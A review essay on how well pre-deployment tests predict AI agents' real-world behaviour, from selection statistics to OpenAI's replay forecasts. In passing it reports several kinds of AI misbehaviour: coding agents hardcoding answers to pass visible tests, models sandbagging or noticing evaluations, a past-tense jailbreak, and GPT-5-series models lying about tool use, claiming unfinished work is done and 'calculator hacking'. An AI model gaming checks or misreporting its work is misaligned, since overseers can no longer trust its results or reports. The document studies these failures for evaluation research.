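# How well testing before deployment predicts what AI agents do in real workflows

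## What a test before deployment is meant to predict

An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also search a database, edit a file or send a payment, then use the result to decide what to do next. Organisations use agents in workflows, which are the sequences of tasks, people, systems and checks that complete a piece of work. Because an agent can move money or delete records by mistake, organisations look for evidence of how it will behave before they use it for real work.

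Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that her new boots arrived with a split sole. The agent finds the order, checks the date against the refund policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, and then issues the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. The workflow also includes the warehouse that takes the boots back, the payment company that returns the money, the fraud team that watches for odd patterns, and the staff who handle the cases the agent passes on.

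The cheapest test is an offline evaluation, in which the agent works through a fixed set of cases, say 500 old refund requests, with no effect on real work, and a grader scores each result. The grader may be a rule, a suite of automatic checks, a language model or a person. The customers who sent the old requests can't answer the agent's new questions, so testing a full conversation requires a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The agent can act in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the order and payment systems where a wrong refund moves no money. If a copy would cost too much, a tool simulator (often another language model) returns the answer that the real order system would have given. The retailer can also use what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations from last month.

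All of these use a substitute for something real, and fidelity is how closely the substitute matches the original in the respects that affect the result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks and IT systems, ranks test environments by realism, from stored data to a small live release. It also lists what an evaluator should report to support a claim at each level. The most realistic levels need live cases, with the agent's output either going unused (shadow running) or reaching a small share of customers (limited release).

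### Behaviour, task and organisation

The retailer may use a test score to predict three things. The first is how the model behaves, such as how often it pays out against policy or tells a customer it has checked an order when it has not. The second is whether the task gets done, so that the customer with the split boots receives the right amount. The third is whether the retailer is better off after counting staff time, fraud, repeat contacts and lost customers. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others.

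A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, can miss changes in a model's behaviour. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. A retailer that tuned its refund agent to sound kinder, and then reran only its test of correct refund amounts, could miss a similar change.

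Predicting results for the organisation from performance on the task is harder. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a close example, a customer support agent. The offline test scores whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under policy. The live outcome is whether the ticket is resolved with no hand-off to a person and no renewed contact within seven days. If the agent correctly refuses a request, but the customer doesn't understand the refusal and writes again within the week, the reply passes the test but the ticket counts as a failure in use.

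Firms usually validate a test by checking that an automatic grader agrees with people about single replies, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, points out that neither check shows whether raising the test score will improve the live outcome. To find out, a firm needs a record of how much each past change to the system moved the test score and how much it moved the outcome in an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. He takes the idea from clinical trials, where a drug can improve a blood marker without lengthening anyone's life, even if the marker closely tracks survival from patient to patient.

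Schultzberg applied the method to 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. The test effects predicted the live effects only weakly, although both measurements were precise. His illustrative decision rule sent all 183 changes to a live test. The result shows that a precise test can predict poorly, but Upworthy's experiments are too different from tests of agents that issue refunds to show how often this happens with agents.

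Evidence on the organisation's side comes mostly from software. METR, a research body that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in codebases they knew well. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although the developers had expected to save time. Raw estimates from a later METR study are consistent with a speed-up from newer agents, but selective participation and unreliable time records prevented a firm figure. The earlier slowdown is therefore no guide to current agents. The trial still shows that measuring whether a tool can do a task is different from measuring whether people who have the tool finish sooner, though people tend to confuse the two.

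Salman and colleagues also compared two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. Each fully completed 26% of 23 closely monitored prompts, but OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot and used about 19 times as much memory at its peak. A firm paying for the computers would therefore not consider the two systems equal, despite their equal completion rates.

### Rank, direction and rate

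Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. If the retailer is choosing between two suppliers, it only needs to know which agent is better. If it already runs an agent and wants to install an update, it needs to know whether wrongful refunds will become more or less common. If it is setting money aside for those refunds or deciding how many staff must stand by for hand-offs, it needs a numerical estimate.

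For the choice between agents the usual measure is a rank correlation. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each agent's rank in the test and its rank in use, and for n agents without ties computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five refund agents rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in the test, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in use. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Although this correlation is high, a retailer that bought the top agent in the test would get only the second-best agent in use. How useful a given correlation is to a buyer depends partly on how much the agents differ in performance.

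Predictive validity, in general, is how closely test results track results in use. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, define it more narrowly, as the correlation between an agent's rank on the cases in the test and its rank on cases outside it. Their figures come from an industrial maintenance contest that drew 149 teams and had both public and hidden tests. The public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and at −0.13 for execution, across 13 teams. The 95% interval for execution ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be negative or moderately positive. Planning scores also fell by an average of 11.3 points from the public set to the hidden one, so a ranking can hold up fairly well even when the scores drop. Patel and colleagues read the contest as evidence about deployment, but the hidden set was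 still a test, and the comparison leaves out whatever else changes when an agent works with live equipment and the people who run it.

A weak correlation between test and live results can understate how well the test predicts, because noise in either measurement pulls the correlation towards zero. Schultzberg illustrates this with invented figures for his support agent. The true test effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects, a correlation of about 0.77. Because of sampling error, only 80% of the observed variation in test effects is real, and only 50% of the variation in live effects measured by A/B tests. The share that a firm would compute from its own records is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, a correlation of about 0.49. A firm with small A/B tests could discard a good offline test because of that low correlation.

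Directional accuracy is a simpler measure. It is the share of failure types for which the test correctly predicted a rise or a fall. Suppose the current refund agent makes payments that break policy in 12 of every 1,000 cases. Testing predicts a rate of 8 per 1,000 for its successor, and the rate in live use is 10. The test got the direction right, although the fall was half as large as predicted. If the retailer tracks ten types of failure and the test gets the direction right for eight, its directional accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and always predicting a fall would score higher, because most failures become less common from one model to the next. The 80% therefore means little until it is compared with the score from a simple guess.

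The most demanding forecast is of the rate at which a failure will occur. It is well calibrated when the predicted rate is close to the actual one, as when 10 wrongful refunds are forecast per 1,000 cases and about 10 occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI paper on replayed conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measure the error as a ratio, dividing the larger rate by the smaller. The multiplicative error is therefore 2× whether the forecast is 4 per 1,000 and the actual rate is 8, or the reverse. Because the ratio has no finite value when a test finds no failures, they add half a failure to the count and one case to the total before calculating the rate. Zero failures in 1,000 cases is then treated as a rate of about 0.5 per 1,000.

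Ratios suit rare failures because the difference between two low rates looks tiny however bad the forecast was. For one kind of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the realised rate was 35.2, an error of about 21×. The error is only 0.03 percentage points, but over a million conversations it means 352 incidents instead of the predicted 17. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. They also note that a well-calibrated forecast shows whether a failure will become more or less common. This holds as long as the change is larger than the forecast's error. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of two, a predicted rise of 20% is weak evidence that a failure will become more common.

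### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that a system's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or how dangerous it will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap" and treat it as a central difficulty in managing AI risk.

Part of their explanation concerns the tests. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that would not help in real work. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. In some experiments, models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. More and more models can also tell a test from real use, and this evaluation awareness may change what they do.

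The report's next reason is that a benchmark leaves out the users and the consequences. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Nobody can list every failure beforehand, either. Researchers found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes complied when they put the same request in the past tense, and a tester would have had to think of that rewording to find the weakness.

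Some of these reasons are more useful to a firm than others. The retailer can write better test cases and keep them out of any training data, but it can do very little about failures that nobody has imagined. The medical finding describes the gap more than it explains it, because it does not show which difference between the benchmark and the clinic produced the unsafe answers. The evidence also dates from before December 2025 and mostly concerns general-purpose models and public benchmarks. A retailer that tests on its own refund requests, under its own policy, has already removed part of the mismatch, but the report's examples do not show how much remains.

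### How firms test now

Many firms do not have such a test set. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom reported on systems at one of those stages. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams (75%) evaluated their agent without a curated set of tasks and expected answers, relying instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. The other five built their own sets, four of them from material such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

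The survey results are similar but come from smaller samples, since respondents could skip questions. Among the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as grader and 42% used rules. Only 39% of respondents compared the agent with what it replaced, such as older software or human staff, and 26% saw no meaningful comparison to make. Without that comparison, a firm might know that its agent resolves 80% of refund requests but not whether that is an improvement.

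Most of these teams limit the damage a poor forecast can do. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams restrict the agent to a predefined sequence of steps, and 68% of the surveyed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and do not present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They studied only agents that had reached a pilot, so their figures cannot show whether teams with test sets fail less often.

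*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator, out of 50 invited, in December 2025 and January 2026. After a model update or a change of instructions, 63% had low confidence that the new version was better, 7.4% had none, and 25.9% had high confidence. Three of the 27 had a structured test set with automatic grading, and seven had no explicit criteria. At 70% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. The survey results pair low confidence with a lack of reliable evaluation, and high confidence with an established evaluation system, so they do not show whether better testing would have changed anyone's confidence. A company with a large test set could also be confident that a new version was better and be wrong.

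She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 past benchmark runs for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. They found that 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, could reproduce the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. That error is the difference between the short test's score and the full test's. To measure how well the full test predicts the results users get, a firm has to collect outcomes from real use.

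Some outcomes take much longer to appear than others. Programmers can compile and test an agent's code at once. For the insurance agents in the interviews by Pan and colleagues, feedback comes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. The refund agent falls between the two, since a week is enough to see whether a customer writes again, but a disputed payment or a lost customer may take months to show up in the figures.

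## How much choosing by test score improves the choice

A retailer choosing among ten refund agents will probably buy the one with the highest test score. How much it gains depends on how many agents it tested, how closely test scores track results in use, and how much the agents differ. A standard statistical model combines these three factors.

### Picking the top scorer

The model measures each agent's distance from the average in standard deviations, so an agent at +1 is one standard deviation better than the average candidate. Call the test score T and the result in use U, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. This means that each follows a bell curve and that U depends on T through a straight line plus noise:

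U = rT + √(1 − r²) ε.

The noise term ε is unrelated to the test score and also has a standard deviation of 1. It stands for everything about an agent's performance in use that the test misses. Choosing the highest T does nothing to ε, which averages zero. On average, then, the top scorer among n agents lies

r × E[max of n]

standard deviations above the average in use, where E[max of n] is the average size of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve. That is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

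| Agents tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 | 2.92 |

With ten agents, the top scorer performs on average 0.46 standard deviations above the mean in use if the correlation r between test scores and performance in use is 0.3, and 1.08 above it if r is 0.7. Testing 100 agents at r = 0.3 raises the gain only to 0.75. A retailer whose test has an r of 0.3 would need to test more than 3,000 agents to do as well as one that tests ten with an r of 0.7. A perfect test would give a gain of E[max of n], so r is the share of the possible gain that a test captures.

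The gain from choosing the top scorer depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose they resolve 80% of refund requests correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top scorer of ten then resolves about 82.3% in use if r is 0.3 and 85.4% if r is 0.7. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, choosing the top scorer adds only about 1 point even when r is 0.7, and the retailer might as well choose on price.

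The formula also explains why the winner's test score overstates its later performance. Suppose that test scores, like results in use, average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner of ten scores 87.7% in the test on average, but at r = 0.3 it resolves only 82.3% of cases in use. This happens even without cheating, because an agent comes top partly by being good and partly because the test happened to suit it, and only the first advantage carries over. Testing more agents increases the overstatement. With 100 agents, the winner's average test score rises to 92.5%, while its result in use rises only to 83.8%. The retailer can remove the effect of luck in the first set by running the winner once on fresh cases, but the new score will still be too high if the test measures the wrong thing.

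Real candidates fit the statistical model only roughly. Ten agents built on the same language model may differ very little. If the retailer has already dropped the weak agents, the correlation is usually lower among the rest than across the whole market.

### Setting a pass mark

Often there is only one agent, and the retailer has to decide whether its score is good enough. Suppose that half of all agents would succeed in use and that the pass mark lets half of them through. A worthless test would give a group of passers in which half succeed. In the joint normal model, the share of passers that succeed is

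1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula can be derived by plotting the agents with T on the horizontal axis and ε on the vertical. They form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The agents that pass fill the right half of the cloud, and the agents that succeed fill a half tilted from it by arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge of 90° + arcsin(r). Dividing this angle by the 180° that the passing agents fill gives the formula.

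The share of passing agents that succeed is 60% at r = 0.3 and 75% at r = 0.7, so one in four still fails with the better test. The value of r would have to be about 0.95 for nine in ten to succeed. The retailer can also raise the pass mark. If only the top tenth pass, 71% of them succeed at r = 0.3 and 95% at r = 0.7. But the retailer would then reject more than four-fifths of the agents that would have succeeded, which is a problem if good agents are hard to find.

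### More candidates or a better test

The fullest treatment of this trade-off is a paper on drug discovery, *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016). It examines why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, while the tools for finding drugs became much faster and cheaper. The candidates in the paper include molecules, the tests are laboratory assays and animal studies, and the final outcome is approval by the drug regulator.

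They use the same joint normal model but let both thresholds vary. With a pass mark t and a threshold for success s, the share of passers that succeed is

P(T ≥ t and U ≥ s) / P(T ≥ t).

Because good molecules are rare, Scannell and Bosley tried rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many molecules. When r was very low, screening more molecules hardly helped. They hypothesize that medicine has used up its best tests, because a test that predicts well leads to a cure and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests.

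Their rule does not apply directly to a retailer choosing among ten agents. At r = 0.3, going from 10 agents to 100 adds 0.29 standard deviations to the expected result, while keeping 10 agents and raising r to 0.4 adds only 0.15. Starting from 100 agents, raising r to 0.4 adds 0.25, slightly more than the 0.22 gained by going to 1,000 agents. Few firms will ever compare 100 finished agents, but a developer who tries hundreds of prompts and settings can easily reach the point where improving the test helps more than adding candidates.

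Scannell and Bosley also examined several tests in a row, with one candidate in ten good enough and each test passing the top tenth. With a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the outcome, they found one good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, they had to screen 33 for each good one, and with three at 0.6, they had to screen 70. A second test can lower the share of passers that succeed if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the outcome. Suppose the retailer's first test rewards both correct refunds and polished wording, and its second rewards mostly wording. An agent that passes both probably owes much of its first score to wording, so passing the second test makes it less likely that its refunds are correct.

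Firms rarely know r because, as Scannell and Bosley point out, nobody can put large numbers of molecules through every test and then into patients. By the time a field has enough outcomes to calibrate its tests, it has less reason to do so. In practice, developers judge each stage of testing by how well it predicts results in the next. A laboratory assay looks good if the molecules chosen with it do well in animals, even if success in animals is only weakly related to success in patients.

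### Correlations between one test and another

Most measured correlations for agents have the same weakness, because they compare a test with a later test. The industrial maintenance contest described earlier used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of tasks such as diagnosing a faulty chiller or drafting a work order. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that the contest had two tracks. In the planning track, teams changed how the system drew up its plan, and the organisers kept the program that carried it out the same. In the execution track, teams changed that program, and the organisers kept the planning method the same. Everyone used the same language model. Only 11 of the 149 registered teams obtained scores in both tracks and so received a full ranking. The public test had 11 cases, and the hidden test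 had 11 others, about kinds of equipment that the public cases left out.

The contest's correlations between public and hidden ranks, 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution, can be used as r in the selection formula, because rank correlations differ little from r when the data are bell-shaped. The formula then puts the top public scorer among 20 planning entries about 1.3 standard deviations above the average on the hidden cases. For execution, with 13 entries, the interval around the correlation is so wide that the result could be anywhere from 1.1 standard deviations below the average to 0.8 above, so choosing by public score could help or harm.

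Eleven cases are too few to tell similar agents apart. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores among them, and four teams tied for first at 72.73% (8 of 11 cases). If an agent has a 55% chance of solving each case, its score on 11 cases has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from luck alone. The execution team that led on the public cases fell from 72.73% to 45.45% on the hidden cases, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. Luck could explain much of these shifts, though the change of equipment may also have contributed.

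Each team could make up to 50 submissions, and the organisers entered the one with the best public score in the hidden test. Part of the 11.3-point fall in average planning scores is therefore the overstatement that the selection formula predicts, but nobody can separate that part from the effect of any difference in difficulty between the public and hidden tests. In execution, the average fell by only 1.4 points, yet the ranking did not hold at all, so a stable average is no evidence that the best agent in the test is still the best elsewhere.

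The official ranking also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues recalculated the final result under 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. Buyers who rely on a combined score should check whether the winner changes under weights that suit their business.

Ranks held up better than scores in the planning track, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern across eight agent benchmarks. It used results on selected tasks to predict how agents would do on whole benchmarks. Predicted and actual ranks correlated at up to 0.90 in the set-up closest to how a public leaderboard grows over time, while score predictions became much worse. A retailer could therefore rely on a short test to compare two agents, but not to estimate their success rates.

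The correlation falls when the tests cover different work. Exgentic, an evaluation of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues (2026), compared agents' ranks across six dissimilar benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, reports that the correlations between those benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer choosing among ten agents by test score would gain about 0.5 standard deviations at the low end of that range and about 1.3 at the high end. A retailer that has only a coding benchmark can't tell where in the range its own refund work would fall, so the range is of little help to it.

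Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents partly by how well their ranks hold up on new cases, not by average score alone. They would test this with three kinds of case: cases held back at random, cases about a type of equipment left out of the first ranking, and old cases reworded, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant detail. Similar changes lowered scores on a related maintenance benchmark, where the pass rate fell from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the loose phrasing of real operators.

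They would consider their case against leaderboards refuted if, among other things, old and new ranks correlated at 0.85 or more on at least two of these checks. That standard is strict for a buyer, who still gets 70% of the possible gain by choosing with a test that has a correlation of 0.7. The interval for the planning track reaches about 0.85, so even by their standard the contest does not settle whether their case holds.

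A hidden test set usually has the same environment and grader as the public one, so a flaw in the environment or grader can affect both rankings alike and make them agree. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises.

### Agents built to fit the test

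The selection formula assumes that candidates don't change while the buyer tests them, but developers run a test, look at the failures, change the agent and run the test again. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this cycle when the developer is a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software. The researchers gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other agents. The coding agents could try out their work on a few visible cases, and the researchers then scored the finished agents on cases that the coding agents had never seen.

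In five of the tasks, the coding agent had to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. It could submit several versions, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on the visible cases. Over 25 runs, the chosen version beat the original by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones, although both sets came from the same pool. Nine of the 25 chosen versions did worse than the original.

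Luck in choosing a version explains some of the lost gain, but Wang and colleagues also found that in 14 of the 25 runs the builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases. In one run, the coding agent wrote a program that sorted tasks by keyword and followed preset steps for each kind of visible task. The resulting agent scored 59.4 points higher on the visible cases and 15.1 points lower on the others. Changes like these reduce r because they raise the test score without improving the agent.

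The gap was wider in the ten tasks that required building a complete agent from a written description. Eleven of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, and those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. One of them had the answers to its two visible cases written into its code. Two visible cases are very few, and the unseen cases were designed to cover requirements that the visible ones omitted. A retailer with 500 old refund requests has a much better test. But a developer who reruns the same 500 after every change gradually fits the agent to them, and so needs a separate set for the final decision.

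Wang and colleagues also had the same coding agent repeat some tasks under fixed conditions. On one task, its three attempts scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the unseen cases. When builds vary this much, a good score for one agent is weak evidence that the next one from the same source will do well, so the retailer should test the exact build it intends to run.

### Test scores set against live experiments

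Web companies have long been able to compare offline scores with live results by running A/B tests on their visitors. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes this work at the travel site Booking.com, which measures each model's value with a randomised trial. The models predict things such as how flexible a traveller is about the destination. The paper reports that a model with better offline performance did not necessarily bring in more business.

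"150 Successful Machine Learning Models" gives several reasons why a model that scores higher in testing may not bring in more bookings. The feature it supports may already have produced all the value it can. The model may increase a stand-in for bookings, such as clicks, without increasing bookings themselves, or predict so well that it unsettles customers. It may also be slower. In one experiment, increasing waiting time by about 30% reduced conversions (the share of visitors who book) by about 0.5%. A refund agent that reasons for longer to score higher in the test could lose customers in the same way.

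Another reason is that an old model and its replacement often give the same answer. *Learning to Match* (2018), also about Booking.com, gives the example of an old model that is right 80% of the time and a new one that is right 90%. If the new model corrects some of the old one's errors and makes no new ones, the two differ for only one customer in ten, so a live experiment that averages over all customers may show almost no difference. Bernardi and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes only where the two models disagree. The retailer could do this by running both refund agents on each request and following up the requests on which their decisions differ.

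A firm with this kind of experience can set a pass mark based on how large a test gain has to be to matter for its own business. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes a 0.3% gain in an offline score at Airbnb, the home-rental site, as a promising sign that a live test will detect a rise in bookings. The score is higher when the home a guest eventually books appears nearer the top of the search results. By comparison, making the older model 50% larger raised the score by only 0.05 to 0.1%. Airbnb still treated the 0.3% gain only as a reason to run a live test. A retailer buying its first refund agent has no such history, so it can't yet tell whether a 0.3% or a 10% improvement in the test is large enough to matter.

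## Replaying past work through a new model

A developer that releases a new model every few months can build up a record of how accurate its past forecasts were, which a first-time buyer lacks. OpenAI has begun to do this with deployment simulation by comparing the rates of misbehaviour it forecasts before a release with the rates in use afterwards.

### How a replay works

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has been running for a year, and the retailer wants to replace its model with a newer one. In the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe, the retailer first takes a random sample of messages that customers sent to the old agent. It then deletes everything after the sampled message in each conversation. In one conversation, a customer has complained about split boots, the old agent has requested a photograph, and the customer has replied that she threw the boots away. The new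 model receives this exchange, including the request it didn't write, and generates the next reply.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of failure that aren't yet on the retailer's list. The retailer adds any new kinds, writes a grading instruction for each kind on the list, and doesn't change the instructions after that. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind of failure. If the retailer releases the new model, it runs the same graders on real conversations. It can then check whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each known failure became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

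The graders have to stay the same before and after the release, because a grader that became stricter would make an accurate forecast look wrong. But an unchanged grader repeats its mistakes. If it catches only half of all improper refunds, the forecast and the later count can match while the true rate is twice as high. A match therefore shows only that the replay predicts what the grader will flag, so someone still has to check the grader against human judgement.

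The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the test never shows how the customer would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments on misbehaviour in chat, and this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But a refund agent can misread a policy in its first reply and pay out wrongly in its fourth, and a test of single replies could miss the link between the two errors.

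### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They made three forecasts by having each model after GPT-5 respond to conversations that people had held with the model before it.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 did the grading. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind, meaning the researchers fixed it before they looked at the outcomes. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, when it is easier to adjust a method to fit the outcomes.

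The study compared the replay with two other ways of forecasting failure rates. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports on this set in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The prompts cover nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. The other method assumed that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This requires no new testing, so a replay is worth running as a forecast of rates only if it is more accurate.

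The only new failure available to test the audit came from GPT-5.1, which had begun to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues say the audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before the release, although they ran the audit afterwards. They call the evidence limited because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. An audit of real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of failure, so that release could not be used to test whether the method finds new failures in advance.

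### Whether each failure rose or fell

The replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. The one it got wrong was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

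Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts for extremism, so they predicted no change at each release, and the study counted each of these ties as an error. Without extremism, the replay would score 9 of 10 and the older test 7 of 10. The ties are a real weakness, because a test that every model passes perfectly is useless for predicting change, but the older prompts did considerably better on the other kinds of failure than their overall score of 7 of 13.

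For smaller changes, the replay loses its advantage. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Excluding the 13 cases where the change was at least 1.5 times, the replay was right in 8 of 14 and the Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14. Small changes matter less, but nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. A developer who sees a forecast rise therefore can't tell whether it belongs to the group where the replay was right in 12 of 13 cases or the group where it did little better than chance.

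### How common each failure became

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three releases, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. On that scale, a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100, which keeps the most common failures from dominating the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× and notes that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

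These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, invented facts occurred 322.3 times per 100,000 replies and self-harm failures 3.7 times. Almost any forecast that puts the first far above the second will correlate strongly with the real rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5×.

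Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others very bad. All the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
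| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which no one could have done from the old rate alone. For calculator hacking, the failure behind the 21× error mentioned earlier, the replay forecast a fall to less than a sixth of the existing rate, but the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would decide whether the replay beat its rivals. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of failures that later occurred. With K failures in N replies and a forecast rate of p, the score is

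−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. They then took the difference between the replay's score and its rival's for each kind of failure. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average favours the replay at least as strongly as it really did. Against the assumption of no change, 66% of the combinations did so (p = 0.66), so the study gives no support to the claim that the replay is more accurate overall.

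A few kinds of failure determined this result because the score gives most weight to failures that cause many incidents. The replay's success in predicting lying about tools almost exactly offset its error on fabricated facts. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same. The test is therefore weak evidence that the replay is worse than assuming no change, and no evidence that it is better.

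The comparison with the Challenging Prompts gave p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but is not confirmatory. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them improved both methods' results.

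| Version of the analysis | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The last row can't count as a test of a prediction, because the researchers corrected their analysis after seeing the results. Such corrections are often right, and these worked against the researchers' own method. The first row is closest to a developer's position, since only those forecasts existed when OpenAI decided to release the model. In that row, the replay did not clearly beat either rival.

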